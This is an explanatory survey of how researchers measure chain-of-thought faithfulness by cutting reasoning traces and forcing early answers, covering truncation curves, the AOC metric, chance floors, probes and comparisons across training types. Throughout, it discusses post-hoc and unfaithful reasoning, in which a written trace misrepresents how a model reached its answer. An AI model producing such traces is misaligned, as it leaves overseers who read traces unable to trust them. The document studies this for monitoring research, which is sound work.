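# Forced early answering and truncation curves in reasoning-model traces

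## How a trace is cut and an answer forced

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought or trace, before they answer a question. Forced early answering measures how much the answer depends on the trace. A researcher cuts a finished trace partway through, makes the model answer at once, and compares this forced answer with the full-trace answer, which is the one the model gave after all of its reasoning, whether or not it was correct. Repeating the test at successive cuts yields a truncation curve, which plots the share of matching answers against how much of the trace was kept. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and later studies applied it to models that write far longer traces.

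People read traces to check how a model reached a decision. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose doing this with automated monitors that flag suspicious passages. The check works less well if the model reached its decision before writing the trace. A sound argument in the trace then reveals little about why the model answered as it did, and a mistake may not have affected the answer. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the model generates it after the conclusion is guaranteed. They distinguish this from whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process behind the answer. A post-hoc trace can still be faithful, but there is less reason to assume so, because the text did not help produce the answer. Task difficulty probably matters. Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer, the network design behind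 nearly all frontier models, can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to emit a token. Long serial computations must therefore pass through the written text, while short ones can finish without it.

### How the models differ in training

Every model in these experiments starts as a base model, trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The differences between the models come from what developers do after that training.

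An instruction-tuned model goes through two further stages. Developers first train it to reproduce good responses to prompts. Then people compare pairs of its outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely) pushes the first model towards responses that people would prefer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a typical example. Such a model has had no special training in long reasoning and writes a trace because the prompt asks for one. Korbak and colleagues note that this trace is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output.

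An RL-trained reasoning model learns to write long traces by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The plainest case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took a base model and skipped the demonstrations altogether. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A response earned one reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for enclosing its reasoning between two fixed markers, one that opens the thinking and one that closes it. The training algorithm then scored each response against the others in its group:

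score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and their rewards differ only in correctness, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens.

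DeepSeek-R1's training was more complicated. Its developers began with a few thousand example traces in a conversational style, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on selected outputs together with ordinary non-reasoning data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Korbak and colleagues describe the traces of reasoning models as largely free of direct supervision during this kind of training, shaped only by whether they lead to a rewarded answer. That description fits R1-Zero better than R1, because Guo and colleagues also rewarded R1's traces for staying in one language and applied the safety reward to the whole response, including the reasoning. "RL-trained" therefore usually describes a model trained mainly with reinforcement learning but also with other methods.

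A distilled reasoning model learns to imitate the traces of a stronger reasoning model. The best-known family is DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which DeepSeek built by fine-tuning smaller models on R1's output. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the distilled models based on Qwen2.5 range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on about 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning of their own. A distilled model writes long traces that resemble its teacher's, but it was never rewarded for reaching a correct answer through its own trace, so its traces may not contribute to its answers in the same way.

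### Cutting the trace and forcing the answer

Lanham and colleagues illustrate their prompt with an algebra problem about a fictional people, the Huhulians. Of all Huhulians, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to choose, from five options labelled A to E, the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. The first two sentences of the model's four-sentence trace restate the percentages, the third multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and the last names option D.

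The researcher first lets the model write the whole trace and records its answer, D, then splits the trace into pieces. Lanham and colleagues split at sentences, as does *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits the longer traces of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS into paragraphs, cutting wherever the model left a blank line. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also cuts at blank lines, using a prompt that instructs the model to leave one after each step.

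The researcher then keeps the first *i* pieces and discards the rest. With *i* = 2, the Huhulian trace contains both percentages but no product. Given only this truncated trace, the model would go on reasoning, so the researcher has to end the reasoning. With a chat model, a new user turn can do this. Lanham and colleagues use one to ask for the single most likely answer given everything above. Reasoning models are simpler to stop because they mark the end of their reasoning with a special end-of-thinking token, which the researcher inserts right after the cut.

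Even then, the model might begin its reply with more reasoning. An answer prefix prevents this by starting the answer and stopping just before the choice or result itself. The prefix in the 2023 prompt begins "The single, most likely answer is" and ends with an opening bracket, so the natural next token is a letter. Datta and colleagues fit the prefix to the task. They use the start of a structured answer field for multiple-choice questions, the start of a LaTeX answer box for numerical questions, and the start of a tool call, stopping before the tool's name, when the model has to pick a software tool. Boppana and colleagues chose their wording because it most often made the model give a letter immediately.

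The researcher can then record either the model's answer, taken as the most probable token or a sampled one, or the probability of each option. Before it emits a token, the model assigns a raw score to every token in its vocabulary. To get the probabilities, the researcher takes the scores for A, B, C and D alone, exponentiates each, and divides by the sum of the results. This operation, called the softmax, gives four numbers that add up to 1 and show how strongly the model favours each option at that cut.

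The researcher repeats this routine for every *i* from 0 to *n*, where *n* is the number of pieces, and gets the answers *A*₀, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ. The four Huhulian sentences yield five cuts. *A*₀ is the no-reasoning answer, which the model gives without seeing any of the trace. After reading each forced answer, the researcher discards it and makes the next cut from the original text, so one forced answer never influences another. The trace stays the same, and only the amount the model sees before the interruption varies. Such an abrupt interruption may not give a fair reading of the model's state, since the model would not normally have stopped there.

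### From forced answers to a curve

At each cut in a trace, the forced answer either matches the full-trace answer or doesn't. To get a truncation curve, researchers run many questions and plot the percentage of matches at each cut. Since traces differ in length, the horizontal axis usually shows the fraction of the trace kept, from 0 to 100%. The curve ends at 100% by construction when the full-trace answer comes from the same answer prompt as the forced ones, as in the 2023 study. For free-text answers, such as search queries, researchers first have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as a match.

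The vertical axis measures agreement between the forced answer and the model's own final answer. Accuracy instead compares the forced answer with the correct one. If the model answers correctly with no reasoning but ends the full trace with a wrong answer, the no-reasoning answer counts as accurate but not as agreeing. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout, agreement is perfect and accuracy is zero.

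Accuracy and agreement can't be calculated from each other. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Llama-8B-Instruct scored 74% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, both without a trace and after one. The trace could still have changed many answers, because the two sets of correct answers may overlap on as few as 48% of the questions (74 + 74 − 100). In that case, the model switched from right to wrong on 26% and from wrong to right on another 26%. Based on the accuracy figures alone, agreement at the first cut could be anywhere between 48% and 100%.

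Lewis-Lim and colleagues plot a variant of the curve, which shows the probability the model assigns to its full-trace answer at each cut. This variant can show changes in probability that agreement doesn't show. Suppose option D rises from 40% to 95%, and the other three options start at 20% each. The forced answer is D throughout, so agreement doesn't change even though the probability of D more than doubles.

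The area over the curve, or AOC, summarizes a truncation curve as one number. It is the area between the curve and the line of perfect agreement, with both axes running from 0 to 1. The AOC is near 0 when forced answers match the final answer from the start, and it grows as agreement comes later. The three curves below use invented numbers.

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | AOC |
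|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and high | 90% | 92% | 94% | 96% | 100% | 0.06 |
| Steadily rising | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Late-rising | 40% | 40% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 0.375 |

The five cuts divide the axis of the late-rising curve into four strips, each 0.25 wide. By the trapezoid rule, the height of a strip is the average of the curve's values at its two ends, which gives 0.40, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.95. These heights add up to 2.50, and multiplying by the width gives an area of 0.625 under the curve. The AOC is the rest of the unit square, 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. The same steps on the flat curve give heights of 0.91, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.98, an area of 0.9425 and an AOC of 0.0575, or about 0.06.

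The table also shows the three shapes that recur in the experiments. A flat, high curve starts close to the ceiling and can climb only a little. A steadily rising curve gains about the same amount at each cut. A late-rising curve stays low for much of the trace and then climbs steeply. No curve can stay flat and low throughout, because agreement has to end at 100%. AOC alone does not identify the shape. Agreement of 60, 60, 65, 75 and 100% gives an AOC of exactly 0.30, the same as the steady curve in the table, but most of the rise comes in the last quarter.

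A three-sentence trace has four cuts and a six-sentence trace has seven, so the points on their curves don't line up. Lanham and colleagues compute a separate AOC for each trace length and average them, weighting each by the share of traces with that length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues rescale every trace to a common scale, interpolate between cuts, and average the results.

### The chance floor

A forced answer can match the model's final answer by chance. On a question with four options, a model that picks a letter at random will match its final answer 25% of the time, so 25% is the curve's baseline. Forced answers that match at that rate predict the final answer no better than guessing. Tests with different numbers of options have different baselines. The baseline is 20% with five options, 50% with two, and close to zero for open numerical answers.

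Because of this floor, a low reading overstates how often the model already had its eventual answer. The invented late-rising curve starts at 40%. If its questions have four options, and the model already had its eventual answer on a share *k* of them and guessed on the rest, agreement would be *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). Setting this equal to 0.40 gives *k* = 0.20, so an answer was in place for only a fifth of the questions. The floor also limits AOC. Even if every forced answer before the very end were a pure guess, a finely cut curve on four-option questions would have an AOC of about 0.75 rather than 1.

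The real floor can also differ a little from an even split, because models sometimes favour particular letters. A model that always answers A when interrupted will match its full-trace answers only as often as those answers are A. Boppana and colleagues put chance at 28% for DeepSeek-R1 on a four-option test, presumably because the letters were not evenly spread. A model can also score at the floor because it handles interruption badly. On the five-option CommonsenseQA, the three distilled models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested scored 19 or 20% without a trace, about chance, and between 66 and 86% with one.

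### Probes

Some studies check forced answers against a probe, a small classifier that predicts a trace's final answer from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). Researchers record activations from many finished traces, label them with each trace's final answer, train the probe on these pairs, and test it on traces it has not seen.

Datta and colleagues use a simple probe that multiplies each activation at the last token of a sentence by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. This value estimates the probability that the current forced answer already equals the final one. Boppana and colleagues train their probe to predict the answer letter from the activations of all the tokens so far, combined using learned weights that favour informative tokens. The training label is the model's own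 final answer, so this probe, like a truncation curve, concerns agreement with that answer.

A probe needs no closing token or answer prefix and doesn't interrupt the model's reasoning, so it is a useful second measurement alongside a forced answer. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, not that the model relies on that information. A flexible enough probe might also learn to solve the questions itself. To test for this, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance.

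## The first truncation curves, 2023

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the study by Lanham and colleagues on 18 July 2023. The researchers mainly tested an unreleased, instruction-tuned assistant with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. They prompted it to think step by step.

Lanham and colleagues gave the model eight multiple-choice tests on which they expected written reasoning to help. They sampled 100 traces for each question, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the traces differed. The traces averaged four sentences, and 89% had three to six. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer at each cut, and calculated an area over the curve (AOC) for each test.

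| Test | Content | AOC | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | +1.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions from 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
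| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | 63% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | Grade-school science, harder set | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | Grade-school science, easier set | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | +0.8 |

On AQuA, fewer than 40% of the answers given without reasoning matched the full-trace answer. Allowing for chance matches among five options, the model had its eventual answer before reasoning on at most about a quarter of the questions. Agreement stayed low until the last two sentences of the trace. The Huhulian problem, which comes from AQuA, may explain this, because a model cut off after two of the four sentences still has the whole calculation to do.

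On the three science tests, by contrast, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and most of the reasoning looked post-hoc.

### Agreement and accuracy

Lanham and colleagues were surprised to find hardly any relationship between how many answers the traces changed on a test and how much they improved accuracy. Traces can make right answers wrong, which can cancel out the gains from correcting wrong ones. LogiQA ranks second on AOC, yet its accuracy rose by only about one point. On HellaSwag the traces made the model less accurate, but its AOC was still higher than those of four tests on which accuracy improved.

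The figures in the table support this, but only because of one test, AQuA. Across all eight tests, the correlation between AOC and the change in accuracy is about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Without AQuA, it is about −0.1.

AOC correlates much more strongly with the model's accuracy without a trace (about −0.94), and leaving out AQuA barely changes this. Part of the reason is that high accuracy without a trace limits how many answers the trace can change. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace, so the two answers had to agree on at least 92% of the questions (96 + 96 − 100). The trace could have changed at most 8% of the answers, however much the model used it. AQuA has no such limit, because the model usually got the question wrong without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied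 more on its traces for AQuA and LogiQA because it could not do those tests well without them.

### Mistakes, dots and paraphrases

Lanham and colleagues also checked for post-hoc reasoning by planting mistakes. A base model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include an error, and the assistant continued from there to a new answer. In the Huhulian trace, for example, 24% became 20%. The assistant carried the error through to a result of 6%, which was not among the options, and settled on 4.67%. The tests ranked almost the same by AOC as they had under truncation, from 0.52 on AQuA to 0.07 on ARC Easy. The AOC was higher than under truncation on every test, but the mistakes may not account for all of the difference, because the assistant wrote a new continuation each time and could have reached a different answer even from an unaltered sentence.

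Cutting a trace also removes tokens that the model might use for computation it never writes down. To check this, the researchers replaced the traces with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace sampled for the question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any test, and on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly. The researchers also had a language model reword the traces, in case the original phrasing carried hidden information, and accuracy stayed about the same. These results make it more likely that AQuA answers changed under truncation because the model had lost the content of its reasoning, and not just room to compute or a particular choice of words.

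### Model size

A weaker model might need its trace on easy science questions even if a stronger model ignores it. Lanham and colleagues tested this on a series of Anthropic assistants ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight tests, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one did. On six, all except AQuA and LogiQA, it did so more often than any other model in the series. Agreement between answers given with and without reasoning therefore fell as models grew to 13 billion parameters and rose beyond that.

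The paper explains each side of the V differently. Larger models can often answer confidently without a trace, so the trace has little effect on their answers. Smaller models probably can't make good use of one. Below 13 billion parameters, reasoning did little or nothing to improve accuracy on these tests.

They then tested addition, where they could control the difficulty directly. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the model had to write out the sum instead of choosing a letter. The two smallest models did not reliably produce a whole number, so the researchers left them out. On every version of the task, the larger the model, the more often it gave the same answer with and without a trace. Models of a given size also did so more often on the easier versions. This fits the argument of Korbak and colleagues about serial computation, since a network may be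 able to add two numbers in one pass but need to write down running totals for sixteen.

Lanham and colleagues concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task. They suggested that people who need trustworthy explanations might choose a model less capable than the best available.

That conclusion rests on the leftmost point of the truncation curve. To save computation, the researchers didn't truncate the other models' traces and only compared each model's no-reasoning answer with its full-trace answer. They justified this shortcut by noting that the comparison predicts the full results well, such as the order of the tests by AOC. But that order comes from the 175-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't establish that the shortcut works equally well across model sizes. Curves that start at the same level can also differ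 greatly in shape.

### What counts as unfaithful

The 2023 study had no independent way to see how the model reached an answer, so it could not check a trace against the real process. Each test was meant to rule out one way a trace might be unfaithful, and the study acknowledges that its list of ways might be incomplete. It also says that models trained differently could give different results. A base model, for example, might depend more heavily on what it has already written.

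They also noted that reasoning can affect the answer and still be unfaithful. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains how post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. If a question is very easy for the model, it may work out the answer before it writes anything. The trace can then accurately describe that earlier process, even though deleting the trace doesn't change the answer. More questions are easy for more capable models, so on this view the size result is expected and gives no reason to think that larger models misreport their reasoning.

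The essay makes a similar complaint about planted mistakes. Suppose someone inserts into a model's reasoning the claim that everyone in France speaks Italian, and the model still answers that Parisians speak French. Under the test, this counts as ignoring its reasoning, but the model has also given the right answer and avoided repeating a falsehood it would not have written itself. This seems a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that, on easy questions, the written reasoning made little difference to the answer.

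### Letter preferences and the normalised measure

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) raised a more technical objection in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They repeated the size comparison on the same eight tests with three openly available model families: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion), and FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion). They could not test the original Anthropic models, which were not public at every size.

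The smallest Pythia model shows a problem with the 2023 measure. On ARC Easy, its answers with and without a trace agreed 100% of the time, which the measure counts as entirely post-hoc reasoning. But the answers agreed because the model favoured one letter whatever the question, and it got only 22.8% of them right, no better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option in the original data is always A, the same model scored 100% without a trace, but only 26% after the options were shuffled.

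To correct for such habits, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without a trace, the second time with the options in a new random order, and counted how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided:

normalised agreement = agreement with and without a trace / share of questions with the same letter after shuffling

On a test with four options, a model that always answers A scores 1 / 1 = 1. A model that guesses at random agrees with itself a quarter of the time in both comparisons, so it also scores 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. A capable model follows the correct option to its new position, so it gives the same letter only about a quarter of the time. If its answers with and without a trace agree on 90% of questions, it scores 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. A score near 1 means the model agrees with itself no more often than its letter habits would predict.

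Pythia's raw results had the same V shape as Anthropic's, but the V became much shallower after this correction. The weakest models had high agreement mostly because they tended to pick certain letters. Anthropic's small models may not have had this tendency, but Bentham and colleagues could not check. On the other side of the V, agreement in Llama 2 rose with model size both before and after the correction, so the finding that larger models depend less on their traces extends beyond Anthropic's models.

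The 13-billion-parameter figure did not carry over to other model families. Agreement began to rise at about 1 billion parameters in Pythia and apparently below 7 billion in Llama 2. FLAN-T5 had no clear trend, but the published ARC Challenge results for its 77-million and 11.3-billion models are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error, so its figures need some caution. On addition, Llama 2's 13-billion model had the lowest agreement for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, but the comparison is coarse because it covers only three model sizes.

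Bentham and colleagues also fitted a straight line relating agreement to accuracy, using the results of every model on every test. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in agreement before the correction (R² = 0.025) and 74% after it. Some of this increase may come from the correction itself, because its divisor shrinks as a model gets better at following the correct option.

A second check avoids the division. The researchers gave the options in one order for the answer without a trace and in another order for the answer with one, so that a fixed letter no longer produced a match. The link with accuracy was even stronger, with an R² of 0.862. They preferred the first method because this one changes two things at once, the order of the options and the presence of a trace. Their results on ARC Challenge show the effect:

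| Model | Accuracy with a trace | Agreement, same option order | Agreement, different option orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO, 70 million | 24.8% | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| Pythia DPO, 2.8 billion | 25.4% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 56.1% | 65.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 63.1% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 74.7% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

In the last column, agreement and accuracy differ by no more than about four points for every model. A model that is usually right with and without a trace will usually give the same answer both times, because correct answers to a question always match, while wrong answers can be spread over several options. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful, and they advise against using this kind of agreement to measure faithfulness. They suggest that capable models may have absorbed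 the content of the reasoning steps into their parameters, so they can use it without writing it down.

Later work supports their doubts. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (ICLR 2026) tests whether the explanations of 75 models from 13 families mention the factors that influenced their decisions. By that standard, larger and more capable models were consistently more faithful, the reverse of the 2023 size result. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared automatic measures with human judgements of individual traces. They found that 69% of the traces people had marked as unfaithful led to wrong answers. Checking whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful traces at least as well as any purpose-built metric they tested. These findings are hard to reconcile with a measure on which the most accurate models look the least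 faithful.

Researchers still use the AOC. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports one based on the accuracy of the forced answers, at steps of 20% of the trace, and treats a low value as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. Scoring by accuracy ties the result even more directly to the difficulty of the questions. A truncation curve can support a claim about how much of the trace the model needed before it gave its eventual answer. Comparisons between two models or two tests also have to account for how often the model would have been right with no trace.

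### The length of the traces

The traces of 2023 were also very short by later standards. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports an average of 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens for a 14-billion-parameter distilled model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. That is 36 times the 2023 average, though it comes from only 20 responses to 10 mathematics problems. The researchers chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so its traces on easy questions may well be shorter.

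Only three of the five cuts in a four-sentence trace fall partway through the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also observed that the model almost always stated its answer in the final steps, so at some of those three cuts the model may do little more than repeat an answer it has just written. In a 144-sentence trace, a model has room to propose, check and abandon an answer long before the end.

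## Instruction-tuned, RL-trained and distilled models compared

Lanham and colleagues plotted truncation curves for a single instruction-tuned assistant, so they could not tell whether training a model to reason at length changes how much it depends on its trace. In August 2025, Lewis-Lim and colleagues at the University of Sheffield gave the same questions to eight openly available models covering all three training types. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

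- **Instruction-tuned:** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Llama-8B-Instruct
- **RL-trained:** Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, both from Alibaba
- **Distilled from DeepSeek-R1:** R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B

The questions came from five multiple-choice tests. CommonsenseQA supplied 1,221 questions, and StrategyQA supplied 2,290 yes/no questions that depend on several unstated facts. MuSR supplied 750 questions about long stories, split equally between murder mysteries, locating objects and assigning people to teams. The LSAT, the American law-school admission test, supplied 1,009 questions on analytical reasoning, logical reasoning and reading comprehension. GPQA supplied 448 graduate-level science questions.

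Earlier research had found that written reasoning improves accuracy little or not at all on most of these tests, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to know why. A trace might only justify an answer the model already has, or it might change many answers without making more of them correct.

To tell these apart, they measured the probability of the model's full-trace answer at each truncation point and counted how often that answer differed from the one the model gave without reasoning.

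### How often the answer changed

The distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases on average. The instruction-tuned models did so in 25% and the RL-trained models in 24%.

In these averages, the distilled models differed widely from both the instruction-tuned and the RL-trained models in how often their answers changed. The instruction-tuned and RL-trained models changed their answers at almost the same rate, even though the RL-trained models write long traces between the same kind of markers as the distilled models.

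Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that the RL-trained models corrected their initial answers more often than the instruction-tuned ones did. Across nine tests, counting the parts of MuSR and the LSAT separately, the RL-trained models averaged 63.6% accuracy without a trace and 77.2% with one. This gain of 13.6 points equals the corrections minus the new mistakes. If the published 24% change rate weights the nine tests equally, at least 57% of the changes must have been corrections. The instruction-tuned models gained only 0.6 points, so corrections made up at most about half of their changes, and new mistakes nearly cancelled them out.

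The table gives accuracy without and with a trace for one model of each type, all with 32 billion parameters.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B (RL-trained) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87 → 86% | 84 → 87% | 19 → 86% |
| StrategyQA | 69 → 78% | 73 → 81% | 47 → 78% |
| MuSR, team assignment | 58 → 56% | 61 → 75% | 22 → 89% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 64 → 64% | 65 → 71% | 61 → 69% |
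| MuSR, object locations | 53 → 56% | 46 → 50% | 53 → 54% |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 34 → 36% | 40 → 93% | 37 → 80% |
| LSAT, logical reasoning | 85 → 83% | 86 → 92% | 79 → 85% |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 87 → 82% | 85 → 90% | 86 → 86% |
| GPQA | 36 → 47% | 40 → 64% | 38 → 61% |

The average is 24%, but results vary widely between tests. On the LSAT's analytical reasoning questions, QwQ-32B's accuracy rises by 53 points, so its trace must have changed at least 53% of its answers. Qwen3-32B goes from 32% to 89% on the same questions, so at least 57% changed. The instruction-tuned model starts at a similar level and gains two points. The RL-trained models therefore resemble instruction-tuned ones mainly on tests they can already do fairly well without reasoning. On tests they do poorly without reasoning, their traces matter a great deal. Lanham and colleagues saw something similar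 on AQuA.

### The shapes of the curves

The instruction-tuned models had flat curves on most tests. The exception was GPQA, where the probability of the final answer changed more during the trace, although these changes often did not improve the answer.

For the distilled models, the probability clearly rose, and much of the rise often came in a sharp jump near the end, frequently at the last step. Of the two RL-trained models, Qwen3-32B had mostly flat curves outside GPQA, like those of an instruction-tuned model. QwQ-32B's curves moved more, even on questions where its answer never changed. Even the flatter curves tended to rise slightly, so the trace made the model a little more confident in the answer it started with.

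Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the late jump in the distilled models as a sign that the whole trace was needed to reach the answer. That may be right, but a trace usually states its conclusion in the last step. If a model is bad at answering when interrupted, its forced answers will stay poor until the trace contains an answer to copy. The curve would then jump at the end even if its answer had been determined much earlier. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also caution that a flat curve doesn't prove the reasoning was post-hoc, and they ran a separate experiment with misleading cues to investigate this.

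### Why the distilled models stand apart

One possible explanation is that distilled models are less certain at the start and use the trace to make up their minds. To check, Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculated the entropy of each model's probabilities before any reasoning:

normalised entropy = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *k*

where *k* is the number of options. The result is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it spreads it evenly.

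| Test | Instruction-tuned | RL-trained | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| StrategyQA | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| MuSR | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| LSAT | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| GPQA | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the distilled models' accuracy, although they have the highest entropy on four of the five tests. Their entropy on CommonsenseQA was 0.59, which with five options corresponds to giving about 73% to one option and splitting the rest evenly. They typically leaned towards one option, yet they were right only about a fifth of the time, no better than guessing. Something other than the question seems to have driven their choices. A bias towards certain letters, like the one Bentham and colleagues found in the smallest Pythia model, would have this effect.

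The StrategyQA results are even harder to explain this way. The distilled models' entropy of 0.46 corresponds to roughly a 90–10 split between yes and no, but their initial answers were right only 47 or 48% of the time. The RL-trained models were less certain, at roughly 80–20, but their initial answers were right 71 to 73% of the time.

These no-reasoning answers are weak, which probably explains much of the 65% figure. Without a trace, the distilled models score around or below chance in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and test. These include all nine tests for each of the two smaller models and three tests for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Given the chance accuracy on these tests, a model that guesses at the first cut and later settles on an answer will change its answer roughly 70% of the time.

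R1-Distill-Qwen-32B provides the most useful evidence, because its no-reasoning answers are poor on some tests and good on others. On the six tests where its no-reasoning accuracy isn't at chance, that accuracy is within seven points of QwQ-32B's, and it gains about as much from reasoning. In reading comprehension it scores 86% both with and without a trace, so the trace can have changed at most 28% of its answers. On CommonsenseQA, the trace must have changed at least 67%. It seems unlikely that a model able to answer law-school reading questions without a trace would have to guess on everyday ones.

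Lewis-Lim and colleagues offer two explanations based on training. Fine-tuning on R1's worked solutions may have taught the distilled models to apply general procedures to a wider range of questions. The distilled models also had no later training on human preferences, so they weren't trained to write traces that people would like and could use them mainly to reach the answer. Both ideas are reasonable, and the second matches the divide in the averages, since the instruction-tuned and RL-trained models had preference training. Neither explains why R1-Distill-Qwen-32B behaves like the other 32-billion-parameter models on six tests and so differently on three, because its training was the same for all nine. Researchers could test the second idea by adding preference training to a distilled model and comparing it with the original.

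A simpler possibility is that distilled models have had little practice at answering straight away, because they learned from examples in which a long trace nearly always comes before the answer. Instruction-tuned models often answer directly, and Qwen3-32B has a setting for answering without thinking. But lack of practice doesn't explain the good results in reading comprehension either, so each test's format may also matter.

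The distilled models' dependence on their traces may still be real. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 23% on GPQA without a trace and 60% with one, so the reasoning must contribute to that gain. But the change rate can't distinguish a model that has not yet worked out the answer from one that can't yet give it in the required form.

The three groups also differ in ways unrelated to the type of training. Both RL-trained models have 32 billion parameters, while two of the three distilled models have only 7 or 8 billion, so the averages partly compare large models with small ones. The researchers sampled the reasoning models' traces with some randomness but always took the most probable token from the instruction-tuned models. Random sampling can change a few answers by itself, but it can't explain the gap between distilled and RL-trained models because both groups used the same settings. Alibaba has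 not published the full training recipe for QwQ-32B, so it is classified as RL-trained based on its similarity to models like DeepSeek-R1.

### Qwen2.5 models and their distilled counterparts

A fairer comparison would hold the underlying network fixed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. Their nine models include Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each paired with the R1-distilled model of the same size and network design. They tested the models on seven sets of mathematics, logic, planning, knowledge and science questions, using 60 to 300 questions from each.

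For their main measure, they read the model's internal layers as it generates the trace, without interrupting it as a truncation curve would require. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the answer forming there.

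At the end of each step, Li and colleagues check whether the internal reading gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether the correct answer has already appeared in the written trace. Agreement is the share of steps at which both are true or both are false. It averaged 61.9% over all models and tests. In the steps that didn't agree, the internal reading had usually stopped changing while the trace continued.

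Agreement in this sense also differs from agreement on a truncation curve. It compares the internal reading with the text, checking both for the correct answer rather than the model's own final answer. A model that never finds the correct answer, internally or in writing, therefore gets perfect agreement. The researchers also calculated a measure closer to early answering, the share of traces in which the internal probability passed the threshold by the halfway point. Across 56 combinations of model and test, its correlation with agreement was only 0.05, so the agreement figures can't substitute for truncation results.

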